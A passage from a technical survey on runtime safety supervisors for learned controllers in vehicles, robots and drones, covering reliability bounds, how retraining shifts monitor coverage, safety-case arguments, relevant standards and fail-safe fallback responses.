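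Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that $P_{B1}$ can be $10^{-3}$, but that $P_{B2}$ may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$ if a false intervention is dangerous. Testing can ease the requirement on $P_{B2}$. If long tests without a false alarm support a value of $10^{-3}$ per hour for $F_{B2|np}$, a $P_{B2}$ of $10^{-3}$ is enough to reach a rate of one in a million hours.

How low the rate must be depends on the cost of each kind of error. With $c_1$ as the worst cost of a missed hazard and $c_2$ as the worst cost of a false intervention, the total risk per hour is at most

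$$c_1(M_1 + F_A P_{B1}) + c_2(M_2 + F_{B2|np} P_{B2})$$

$c_2$ is small for a warehouse robot that can safely stop anywhere, and the first term matters most. Sudden braking by a car on a motorway can cause a crash, so the same monitor might reduce one risk and add a comparable one.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound depends on engineers having chosen the right property to monitor. A monitor can perfectly check a badly chosen property. On one airliner, the monitor correctly followed its rule but treated real roll rates as faulty data. The warehouse robot has a similar problem because its trigger distance was based on too short a delay.

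Littlewood and Rushby don't include such mistakes in the probability of imperfection. How well a property matches the real danger varies with the situation, so its quality is a matter of reliability, and an assessor has to account for it separately. Suppose the property fails to cover 1% of the controller's dangerous failures. With $F_A$ at $10^{-4}$ per hour, this adds $10^{-6}$ per hour, as much as all the shared causes in the example, even if the monitor is perfect. That 1% also depends on which situations the controller gets into, so the problem of hard situations applies here too.

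Giving the monitor better properties to check reduces the gap. Littlewood and Rushby advise taking these properties from the safety case rather than from the controller's software requirements, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the fault often lies in the requirements. In a car, for example, the monitor should check that there is enough room to stop, not just that the planner delivers a path on time. Tools can generate a provably correct monitor from a formally stated property, which removes programming errors but not errors in the property.

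The bound also doesn't cover what happens after the alarm. In Littlewood and Rushby's design, some larger system, such as the pilots or a redundant subsystem, responds to the alarm. A supervisor that has to stop a car needs a working fallback controller, and that controller's failures add to those the bound covers.

Even possible perfection is hard to justify for many monitors. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that a long run of tests without failures is consistent with both a perfect program and one that fails extremely rarely. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite number of successful tests would not increase confidence in perfection.

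Their solution is "quasi-perfection", which means that the channel's failure probability is below some tiny value $\varepsilon$. A nuclear shutdown system might face 100 demands in 50 years, so an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ would give 99% confidence that it never fails in its lifetime. The bound for a system with a main channel and a backup becomes

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le \varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B$$

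where $p_A$ is the main channel's failure probability and $p_B$ is now the probability that the backup is not quasi-perfect. With $p_A$ at $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ at $10^{-2}$, the bound is about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $10^{-5}$ if $p_B$ referred to true perfection. The weaker claim is easier to support with tests, but $\varepsilon$ then limits what engineers can claim for the whole system. A fleet of cars would face far more than 100 demands, so its supervisors would need a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

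### When the monitor is itself learned

Neither argument probably applies to a learned monitor. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that even a possibly perfect learned model exists for a real application, because failures are too easy to find. If assessors are certain that the monitor is imperfect, $P_{B1}$ is 1 and the bound becomes $M_1 + F_A$, the same rate as without a monitor. The monitor may still prevent many accidents, but engineers have to support that claim by measuring how many hazards it catches.

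*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of the "guards" that decide when the system is leaving its permitted envelope. The guards need more assurance than the learned sensor, and machine learning may make their behaviour impossible to verify. This is sensible, but if the guard and the primary controller share a learned sensor, the sensor's errors belong in $M_1$, and a proof about the guard cannot reduce them.

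The remaining quantity is coverage, the share of hazards that the supervisor detects and prevents from becoming accidents. The accident rate equals the hazard rate multiplied by the share of hazards the supervisor fails to stop. This is true by definition for any particular controller, but it is misleading if engineers measure coverage with one controller and apply the result to another.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

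Suppose a controller creates 100 hazards and the supervisor stops 90 of them, which leaves 10 accidents. After more training, the controller creates only 40 hazards over the same distance. Most of these are unusual, and the supervisor stops only 24, which leaves 16 accidents. The car is now less safe, even though the controller has improved and the supervisor hasn't changed. To keep accidents at 10, the supervisor would have to stop 30 of the 40 hazards.

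In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether this can happen. They trained a neural network controller to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved five versions during training. Their monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles with a lidar, which the controller didn't use, and triggered emergency braking based on the braking distance and the obstacle's relative speed.

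Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every run with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They recorded earlier alarms as false without letting them affect the car, so the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one.

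The clearest comparison is between the second version and the fifth, which were the two best drivers overall without the monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
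| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the extra training reduced the controller's own crashes by 26% but increased the complete car's crashes by 18%. The second version had made mistakes that the monitor was good at correcting. If engineers had measured coverage with the second version and assumed it still applied to the fifth, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

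The monitor still helped every version, and the car was safer with the fifth version than with the first at every traffic level. In normal traffic, the increase from the second version to the fifth was only 4%, which may be due to chance. The simulated car also crashed far more often than any real product would. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is, but its existence is enough to undermine a safety argument that assumes constant coverage.

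The closest later experiment found the same mechanism but a better outcome. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang et al., 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model that judges from a picture whether the arm succeeded. The model cannot intervene, so the experiment does not replicate the driving study. Guan and colleagues improved the arm's controller by repeatedly refitting it to attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successful, and left the vision-language model unchanged.

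Success rose from 66.8% without training to 97.0% with it. One remaining type of failure was a "hover", in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor. The judge wrongly accepted 31.1% of hovers without training and 50.0% with it, but hovers became so rare that accepted hovers fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

The likely reason is the height of the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the tray's rim, where the rim can hide the gap under the cube, and none of 160 above it. Training increased the share of hovers below the rim. But refitting the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, also raised the accepted share, to 41.4%, so part of the effect comes from the fitting method. The main result also comes from one combination of judge, task and camera view, with only 175 hovers after training.

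An improved controller therefore makes the system safer only if the number of hazards falls by a larger factor than the share missed by the supervisor rises. In the example with 100 hazards, the number of hazards fell by a factor of 2.5, but the share missed rose fourfold, from 10% to 40%. For the robot arm, hovers became about nine times rarer, while the share missed rose by a factor of only 1.6. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the number and the share of failures missed, along with tests near the boundary between success and failure.

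### What an update does to the claim

A possibly perfect monitor avoids much of this problem. $P_{B1}$ doesn't depend on which hazards the controller creates, so the bound still holds after an update as long as the controller's failure rate and the shared causes haven't increased and the monitored property still covers the danger. For any other monitor, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component. This is much more work than testing each alone, especially for manufacturers that often retrain their software.

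*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) extends the requirement to changes in the monitor and the backup controller. The joint check should cover detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible. The paper also warns against raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions, since this can hide declining safety. Fewer interventions may mean that the controller has improved or that the monitor is missing more.

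The vehicle can change as well. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a small vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Its supervisor, a safety filter, kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance. A vehicle that is 20% heavier needs 20% more distance to stop from the same speed with the same braking force.

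When Stolz and colleagues changed the vehicle's mass or braking force without updating the filter, collisions occurred. Updating the filter's parameters prevented them. They propose linking the filter to the vehicle's engineering models, so that a change in one automatically updates the other, and retraining the learned controller if its performance drops too far. This should work well for a redesign, but brakes that wear out unnoticed would not trigger an update.

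### How standards divide the claim

Standards use integrity levels to specify how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four. For functions that operate continuously or often, level 1 corresponds to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. For functions that must act only occasionally, the levels are defined by the probability of failing on demand, which is between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$ for level 1.

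The standard separates a machine's ordinary control system from its safety-related systems and limits what developers may claim for the control system. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, a help page from an automation supplier, summarises the rule in clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1. Developers who don't want to treat the control system as safety-related must assume a rate of more than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. They must also demonstrate that the system achieves the assumed rate, identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate from the safety-related systems.

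If the target for the whole machine is $10^{-7}$ per hour and the controller's rate is about $10^{-5}$, the supervisor may fail on at most about one demand in 100, which is roughly level 2. This calculation again multiplies two failure probabilities, so it depends on the two systems being separate. Part 5 of the IEC standard illustrates common cause failures of the control system and the safety system.

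ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and uses "QM" for functions that need only ordinary quality management. Developers may split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, at levels C and A, B and B, or D and QM, which is called decomposition. Each element must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself. If one element is the normal function and the other is its safety mechanism, the safety mechanism should get the higher level. Decomposition reduces the rigour required in developing the elements, but it doesn't relax the limits on random hardware failures for the whole function.

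Aircraft guidelines have a similar rule. Littlewood and Rushby cite an example in which a system can reach Level A, the highest level, with a main channel at only Level C, but its monitor must be at Level A.

### Less rigour in the primary controller?

A supervisor can justify less rigorous development of the primary controller only for hazards that the supervisor can prevent by itself. For example, a supervisor that checks stopping distance can support part of the safety claim about collisions with obstacles it detects, but not the claim about red lights. In the KTH architecture, only the primary controller has to detect other road users, so the supervisor does not justify less rigorous development of the controller for hazards involving those road users.

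The controller's own failure rate must also be limited. If it rose from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ per hour in the earlier example, the bound would increase tenfold, to $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The supervisor would have to intervene 100 times as often, and each intervention relies on a fallback controller that can also fail.

Within these limits, a good supervisor saves much testing. To support a rate of $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour with 95% confidence, a controller has to run for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Supporting $10^{-7}$ directly for the complete vehicle would take 30 million hours. But after a substantial update to the controller, the 300,000 hours may no longer be valid evidence, and unless the monitor is possibly perfect, engineers also have to measure its coverage again.

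## How does the supervisor enter the safety case, and what do standards ask of it?

A failure rate is only useful in a safety case if engineers can also show which hazards the supervisor covers and why its interventions are safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), sponsored by the British defence laboratory Dstl, provides a template for this argument. Its example is a learned sensor with a supervisor around it. The main claim, that this subsystem is safe, rests on three others: that the sensor performs well enough, that the "guards" (the paper's word for monitors) detect when the system is about to leave its permitted envelope, and that a recovery action brings it back.

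A further "side claim" has to justify why these three together are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues see nothing remarkable in the structure of the template, and place the real work in this side claim. It has to cover independence and harmful interventions, among other things. A separate template deals with hazard analysis. Taken together, the templates require engineers to support five claims about a supervisor:

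- They have identified the hazards it must cover.
- It detects those hazards in time.
- Its response is safe.
- It is independent enough of the primary controller.
- It adds no unacceptable hazard of its own.

### The five claims at a traffic light

A good test case is one of the guards that Bloomfield and colleagues mention, which checks a car's learned camera system for detecting traffic lights. The guard uses satellite positioning and a map to work out where a light should be, and it limits the car's speed if the camera does not find one there.

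This guard covers the hazard of a missed light, but not a red light that the camera detects and misclassifies as green, or unmapped temporary lights at roadworks. The safety case has to list these gaps and assign them to other measures.

Whether the guard reacts in time depends on the road's speed limit. In one test that Bloomfield and colleagues cite, a detection system needed up to 1.6 seconds to find every red light. Suppose the guard waits that long for the camera, starting 80 metres from the light, and the car then brakes at 4 m/s². At 14 m/s, a normal speed in town, the car travels about 47 metres before it stops. At 25 m/s it travels about 118 metres, so it passes the light. The claim therefore holds only for an operational design domain with a low enough speed limit.

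Bloomfield and colleagues do not develop the claim about the response, because engineers can write the recovery action as conventional software and verify it with established methods. This verification can show that the car slows down on command, but not that slowing down is safe at that spot with other cars close behind.

Many systems use the map to decide where to point the camera, so a wrong position estimate could cause errors in both, and the guard may be less independent than the differences between a map and a camera suggest. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for an analysis of such shared inputs. If engineers cannot remove the dependence, they can justify some of it and lower their confidence to match. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports that experts at a seminar in April 2024 similarly warned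 against claiming diversity without proof that the components are sufficiently dissimilar.

The guard also creates a hazard. If the city removes a traffic light and nobody updates the map, the car will slow down at that junction for no visible reason, so the safety case must also claim that the map stays up to date. Other false interventions can be far more dangerous. In the airliner case that Littlewood and Rushby describe, the monitor classified real roll rates as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit's instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for that subsystem, and that its designers should have considered larger changes, such as a fault-tolerant data bus. Working through the fifth claim can therefore lead engineers to remove a supervisor from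 the design.

### Detection is the hardest claim

For a supervisor that watches learned perception, the claim about detection is usually the hardest to support. Some guards are easy to test, such as a photocell that detects when it is too dark to fly a drone, because the limit for acceptable light is clear. Guards against subtler problems have no clear limit. A network can learn to give a confidence value with each answer, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this value is not a probability. Engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and repeat the process whenever the network changes.

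A guard also cannot detect some errors. For example, a small change in the input can make a network's output jump, and the guard accepts the new output if it is still within the permitted envelope. Testing a guard properly may take more varied data than validating the network.

A safety case also needs a measure of how often the system fails when it has to act, but the available benchmarks report averages over a collection of images. Bloomfield and colleagues list claims that might be feasible with existing evidence, for example that a tracker identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least one second, though they call their examples rather speculative. Even a solid figure of this sort would not show what happens to the other 20%, or how much one second matters at a given speed.

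The side claim is subject to the same uncertainty, and to some of its own. If the guard and the network disagree, something has to decide between them, and Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the principles for doing so are still an open problem. The seminar's experts also thought that rule-based monitors are unlikely to be possible for some learned components. In their view, safeguarding learned components with conventional ones gives confidence but greatly reduces the learned system's ability to cope with new situations.

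### Monitoring the claims of the safety case

Littlewood and Rushby advise taking the monitored properties from the safety case, partly because of an incident in 2005. An Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped over Europe. The tanks feeding them were empty and those feeding the other two engines were very low, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

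Two computers on the A340 control the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one sends the commands. Both had known faults that day but met the minimum requirements for flight. The one the system judged healthier gave correct commands but could not put them on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

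The designers had a mistaken idea of what makes a computer healthy, and this mistake had entered the requirements of several components. A monitor that checks a component against its own requirements is therefore unlikely to find this kind of problem. But a safety case for the fuel system would surely state how fuel should be distributed among the tanks. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor for this property could have raised the alarm quite early in the flight and would probably have caused few false alarms.

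They mention in a footnote that this advice leads to a puzzle. The safety case should already contain evidence that the primary controller keeps the fuel properly distributed. If that evidence is sound, the monitor is redundant because it will never have anything to report. They answer that the monitor protects against the possibility that the safety case is flawed.

The answer works for a controller that engineers believe to be safe by itself. Many supervisors for learned systems have a different role. In BMW's simplified example, the channel that does the normal driving has no safety-critical duties, so the safety case doesn't claim that this channel avoids collisions. The supervisor is then a necessary part of the safety argument and therefore cannot also serve as a reserve against errors in it. If the claims about the supervisor are wrong, something else has to provide the protection.

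An intervention also means something different in each role. If the safety case assumes that the controller creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 100 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day should need about one justified intervention every ten days. If that rate is correct and the events are independent, the probability of five or more in ten days is only about 0.4%. Five justified interventions in that time would therefore mean that the safety case is probably wrong about the controller, even if the supervisor prevented all five accidents. If the case instead claims that the controller never creates the hazard, a single justified intervention refutes that claim.

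### Looking for evidence that would defeat the case

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, say that developers mostly choose what to monitor by engineering judgement, or because the information happens to be available. Their proposed method is to go through the safety case before deployment and ask what could happen in operation to make each element untrue.

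One example is the part of a self-driving car's safety case that deals with object detection. The top claim is that the detector meets a safety requirement. One branch supports this claim with test results, including the claims that the test cases were sufficient and that the test platform was representative of the real vehicle. The other branch covers the detector's design and how the developers built it.

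For each element, the analyst writes a "challenge claim" that would undermine it and names the evidence that would support the challenge. For example, the claim that the test platform was representative no longer holds if someone has since changed the vehicle, and the evidence would be a report of the change. Before deployment no such evidence exists, so the challenge is only hypothetical.

In the last step, the analyst decides how to notice the evidence if it appears, by specifying what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and a trigger that counts as evidence against the case. For the top claim, the operator monitors how many pedestrians the whole fleet fails to detect. The criterion is misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate more than 10% above the rate in testing. The detector performed comfortably better in testing than required, so a car that slightly exceeds the trigger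 still meets the requirement. The trigger is an early warning that the car is not performing as predicted in the safety case.

The method yields nine triggers for the example. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do not sort them by urgency, so the last column is an assessment of what each one would mean for a vehicle on the road:

| What to monitor | Trigger | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | It stops supplying data to the detector | Within seconds, by the supervisor |
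| Camera images | Light, surfaces or colours fall outside the range in the tests | Within seconds, by the supervisor; a review if it happens often |
| Software version | An unapproved version is running | Before the vehicle drives |
| Vehicle hardware | Someone has modified the vehicle | Review before it returns to service |
| Missed pedestrians across the fleet | The rate is over 10% higher than in testing | Review of the safety case |
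| Software errors | Someone finds an error in object detection | Review, with immediate limits on use if it is dangerous |
| Incident reports | A detection incident may have been hazardous | Review, with immediate limits on use if it could recur |
| Camera calibration | The last one was over six months ago | Maintenance |
| Camera drift | It is faster than the design assumed | Maintenance, and a review of claims that rely on the camera |

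Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count all of these as run-time monitors, including the maintenance records, but only the checks on the lidar and the images clearly belong in a supervisor that acts while the car is moving. The same data can also be useful to both the supervisor and the developers. An image outside the tested range is a reason for the car to slow down, and a growing number of such images across the fleet suggests that the developers misjudged where the cars would be driving.

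### From a trigger to a decision

When a slower trigger fires, people have to investigate. If the fleet misses too many pedestrians, the test evidence may be wrong, or the cars may be driving in conditions the developers did not expect. The problem may affect every car or only those in one region. The trigger may also have been badly chosen, in which case nothing is wrong.

The operator might then answer that other sensors still detect the pedestrians, so the overall risk is well within tolerable limits, or that the misses came from a single, very unusual situation. Without a good answer, the operator can lower the speed limit, keep the cars out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. The safety case should state these restrictions for as long as they apply.

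This method gives every monitor a documented reason. If a regulator asks why the operator tracks camera drift, the safety case shows which claim drift would undermine. However, the example leaves out a practical difficulty with the trigger for missed pedestrians. A car can't detect which pedestrians it has missed, so the operator needs another way to find them, such as a different sensor or people who label recordings.

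The other difficulty is that the number of misses varies by chance. Suppose the detector missed one pedestrian per 1,000 miles in testing. If the operator applied the trigger to every 1,000 miles separately, about 26% of these stretches would exceed the limit with two or more misses, even if nothing had changed. A 10% increase would begin to be distinguishable from chance only after roughly 270,000 miles. A large fleet covers that distance quickly, but a small pilot project might not cover it in a year. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy planned further case studies and had not yet evaluated how effective the resulting monitors are in operation.

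### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, requires similar monitoring through safety performance indicators. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) describe such an indicator as a measured value that engineers compare with a threshold and link to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when the value has not crossed it.

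The standard distinguishes between lagging indicators, which record harm or incidents, and leading indicators, which warn of trouble before a serious loss. A set of indicators must include some leading ones. Ratiu and colleagues list unexpected activations of a fail-safe as a leading indicator, so the record of a supervisor's interventions is useful evidence even if no harm followed.

Since a fall in interventions can be a good or a bad sign, the operator should also count near misses in which the supervisor did not act. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later losses and recalibrating the indicators. If interventions fall while collisions rise, the supervisor's coverage has probably declined.

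Ratiu and colleagues add "meta-SPIs", which are indicators for the other indicators. One of them reports any loss that happened although no indicator lower in the safety case had crossed its threshold. This is a sensible way to check whether the indicators gave warning, but it works only after a loss has happened. Ratiu and colleagues present it as initial work, and doubt whether any set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open environment.

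A crossed threshold is much more serious when it violates a claim about the whole vehicle than when it violates a claim about a single component. Component claims can fail fairly often without harm, because other safeguards and margins stop the problem from spreading. The time people have to respond depends on the added risk and the size of the fleet. For example, if a newly discovered fault causes one serious accident every 5 million miles, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day can expect one in 25 days. A fleet of 10,000 can expect one in two and a half days, which may be too little time to find the cause and test a correction. The operator of a large fleet therefore needs restrictions that it can apply before anyone understands the fault.

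The seminar's participants discussed a more quantitative use of such data. The developer of a strong safety case could start with an estimate of how likely each claim is to be true, called a prior, and update it as the fleet drives. A simple version counts only unwanted events, such as collisions, while a more detailed one also updates the claims about individual components. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that it is still unclear how to handle correlated measurements or how to combine confidence across a whole safety case. Correlation is hard to avoid with a supervisor, since fog may increase missed pedestrians, unfamiliar images and interventions at the same time.

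### A standard for the supervisor itself

The most detailed requirements for a supervisor come from aviation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), written mainly for drones, describes an architecture for aircraft that contain a "complex function", meaning one not developed to accepted aerospace standards. The function may be a learned autopilot or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. The practice makes a supervisor optional. Developers can use one instead of, or in addition to, the usual approach of assuring each component during development, and the practice sets conditions for those who do.

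The supervisor has four parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function is the fallback controller, and a switch selects whose output the aircraft uses. Unlike the complex function, all four must be "assured", which means there is enough evidence that they were developed with sufficient rigour. A separate safety assessment determines how much rigour is required.

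Many supervisors rely on data from unverified components, and the input manager addresses this weakness. The other three parts may not use such data until the input manager has validated it and checked that independently measured values are consistent with each other under known models of behaviour. For example, a reported position should match the aircraft's earlier position and speed. This can expose a faulty sensor, but not an obstacle that no sensor has detected.

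ASTM also distinguishes the "predefined bounds", within which the aircraft is safe, from the monitor's trigger threshold, which is derived from them. Any violation of the bounds counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The distinction resembles the one between the safe set and the recoverable set. The supervisor covers only operating conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it, so a safety case that counted everything the monitor can detect would overstate the supervisor's coverage.

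According to ASTM, a monitor lets manufacturers change the complex function after initial certification with less need to modify the approval. The results of Terrosi and colleagues suggest that such changes are much safer if the monitor's proof covers every possible output of the complex function than if the evidence comes from tests with an earlier version.

The practice does not cover the integration of hardware and software. According to its introduction, there was no accepted formal guidance at the time for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Following the practice therefore gives a manufacturer a recognised set of requirements to verify, but does not by itself lead to certification.

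### Rules that ask for a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues count UL 4600 among the standards that set high-level goals without prescribing exactly how to meet them. The standard requires a safety case with performance indicators, and a manufacturer may use a supervisor as part of that case. If the software changes, the manufacturer must consider whether the indicators need to change too. A company could have excellent indicators without any supervisor, but indicators only inform people and do not replace a component that can brake the car.

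The functional safety standards for industry and cars, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, treat a supervisor mainly as a separate safety function that can reduce what engineers must demonstrate about the primary controller.

The newest rules come from the United Nations, whose forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two parallel texts. One is a regulation for vehicle approval, which covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country has to implement through its own law, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for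 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Manufacturers must present a safety case, monitor their vehicles after deployment, and have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The draft global regulation of January 2026 required a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

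The UN rules on automated driving require a level of safety without reducing it to a list of numbers, so lawyers' seemingly conflicting descriptions of them can both be right. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the rules performance-based and technology-neutral, while Sidley stresses that the draft did not rely on explicit performance metrics. GlobalAutoRegs's record of the forum's March session quotes the Japanese co-chair of the working group, who similarly said that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service.

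A technology-neutral rule of this kind presumably permits a supervisor without requiring one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, draft guidance on the rules covers how a system should perform in normal, critical and failure situations. A supervisor would matter mostly in the last two. A manufacturer that relies on one would have to convince the approval authority, case by case, that the supervisor's coverage, timing and independence are sufficient. This gives designers freedom, but the authority's staff must be able to recognise a weak argument about a supervisor without the help of a fixed pass/fail test.

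## What should the system do once the supervisor has intervened?

A warehouse robot should usually stop. Stopping from 2 m/s takes about a metre, and once the robot stands still on a flat floor, it needs no working sensors, computer or motor to stay safe. The usual downside is that the robot blocks an aisle.

Stopping is not always safe, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway depends on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop, and may not see that far in a curved tunnel.

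Braking can be dangerous even for a slow land vehicle. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes an off-road vehicle that detects a previously hidden obstacle while climbing a slope. When its collision avoidance slows it down, the vehicle loses traction, starts to slide and may roll over. Wolf argues that it can be more reasonable to hit the obstacle and reach a safe state later, where the terrain allows it, as expert drivers do. To make that choice, a supervisor would have to compare the risk of braking with the risk of hitting the obstacle, which is much harder than detecting either risk alone.

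### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by entering a state in which it can remain without further action. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps in a reduced form, for as long as its function is needed. The warehouse robot can be fail-safe, while an aircraft's flight control has to be fail-operational. A driverless car is in between, because it may have to keep driving for a minute or more to reach a good place to stop.

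Driving for that minute requires a much more complex supervisor. Its fallback controller has to follow the lane, avoid other vehicles and find a place to stop, using sensors, power, brakes and steering that still work after the failure. Zheng and colleagues cite Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which has redundant brakes and steering so that the car remains controllable if a component fails. They add that redundancy is expensive and heavy, and that the logic for switching between redundant systems can itself fail, a problem that research on algorithms mostly neglects.

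A longer fallback is also more likely to fail. If a fallback controller fails on average once every 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails is about one in 7 million during a five-second stop and one in 5,000 during a two-hour flight to an airport. Engineers therefore need far stronger evidence that a controller is reliable if it has to fly to an airport, and they have to collect that evidence across far more situations.

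### From a speed limit to an emergency stop

Designers can limit this burden by matching the response to what still works. The American robotaxi company Cruise used a scale of five "degraded states" for its cars. The engineering firm Exponent reproduced it in an accident investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator:

| State | What is wrong | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
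| DS1 | A harmless malfunction | Work normally for the rest of the shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return to base |
| DS3 | A malfunction that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the primary driving function | Slow down gradually under a secondary driving function and steer out of places such as junctions |
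| DS5 | Total loss of the primary driving function | Stop quickly in its lane |

Towards the bottom of the scale, the responses demand less of the car but leave it in worse places.

The mildest response is a speed limit. The supervisor needs a reliable speed measurement and control over the motor and brakes, while the primary controller still has to perceive and steer. Slowing the warehouse robot from 2 m/s to 1 m/s cuts its braking distance from 1 metre to 25 centimetres, so it doesn't need to see as far ahead. Zheng and colleagues mention an autonomous e-scooter whose supervisor caps the speed when an obstacle suddenly appears. A speed limit helps when perception has become less accurate, but if the primary controller cannot detect a pedestrian at all, the car will still hit that person, though at a lower speed.

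A restricted mode limits where the machine may go or what it may do. Nearly everything on the machine must still be working, including whatever it uses to check that it is keeping to the restriction. In another of the review's examples, a drone loses the radio link to its pilot, and the supervisor changes the pilot's last commands as little as possible to keep the drone inside a permitted area. This only works while the drone can determine its own position.

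Driving to the roadside is the most demanding of the four responses. The car has to find a free space, detect traffic beside and behind it, and steer, brake and usually accelerate, and some of these abilities may be impaired. One method in the review plans a safe stop for a car whose power steering has failed, using only the steering force that remains. Others deal with a failed sensor by placing imaginary obstacles in the area the sensor no longer covers. This prevents the car from steering into something it cannot detect, but may leave no permitted path to the roadside.

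An emergency stop needs working brakes and, on most roads, some steering. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s takes five seconds and 50 metres to stop, which is far enough to leave its lane on a bend without steering. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" for a power failure that disables all external positioning. It relies only on wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors, so the car can estimate its own movement but cannot detect anyone who steps in front of it.

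Ideally, the car should also take account of the traffic behind it before braking hard. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise recalled its software in August 2024 because the cars could brake unexpectedly, for example after wrongly predicting the path of a vehicle following closely.

### What a proof of a safe stop covers

Zheng and colleagues express fail-safe supervision in mathematical terms. Unlike a safety filter, a fail-safe policy ends the task, so its goal is to reach a particular set of states and remain there. The policy is valid if there is a finite number of steps $K$ such that

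$$x_k \in X_{safe} \;\text{ for } 0 \le k \le K, \quad\text{and}\quad x_k \in X_{MRC} \;\text{ for all } k \ge K$$

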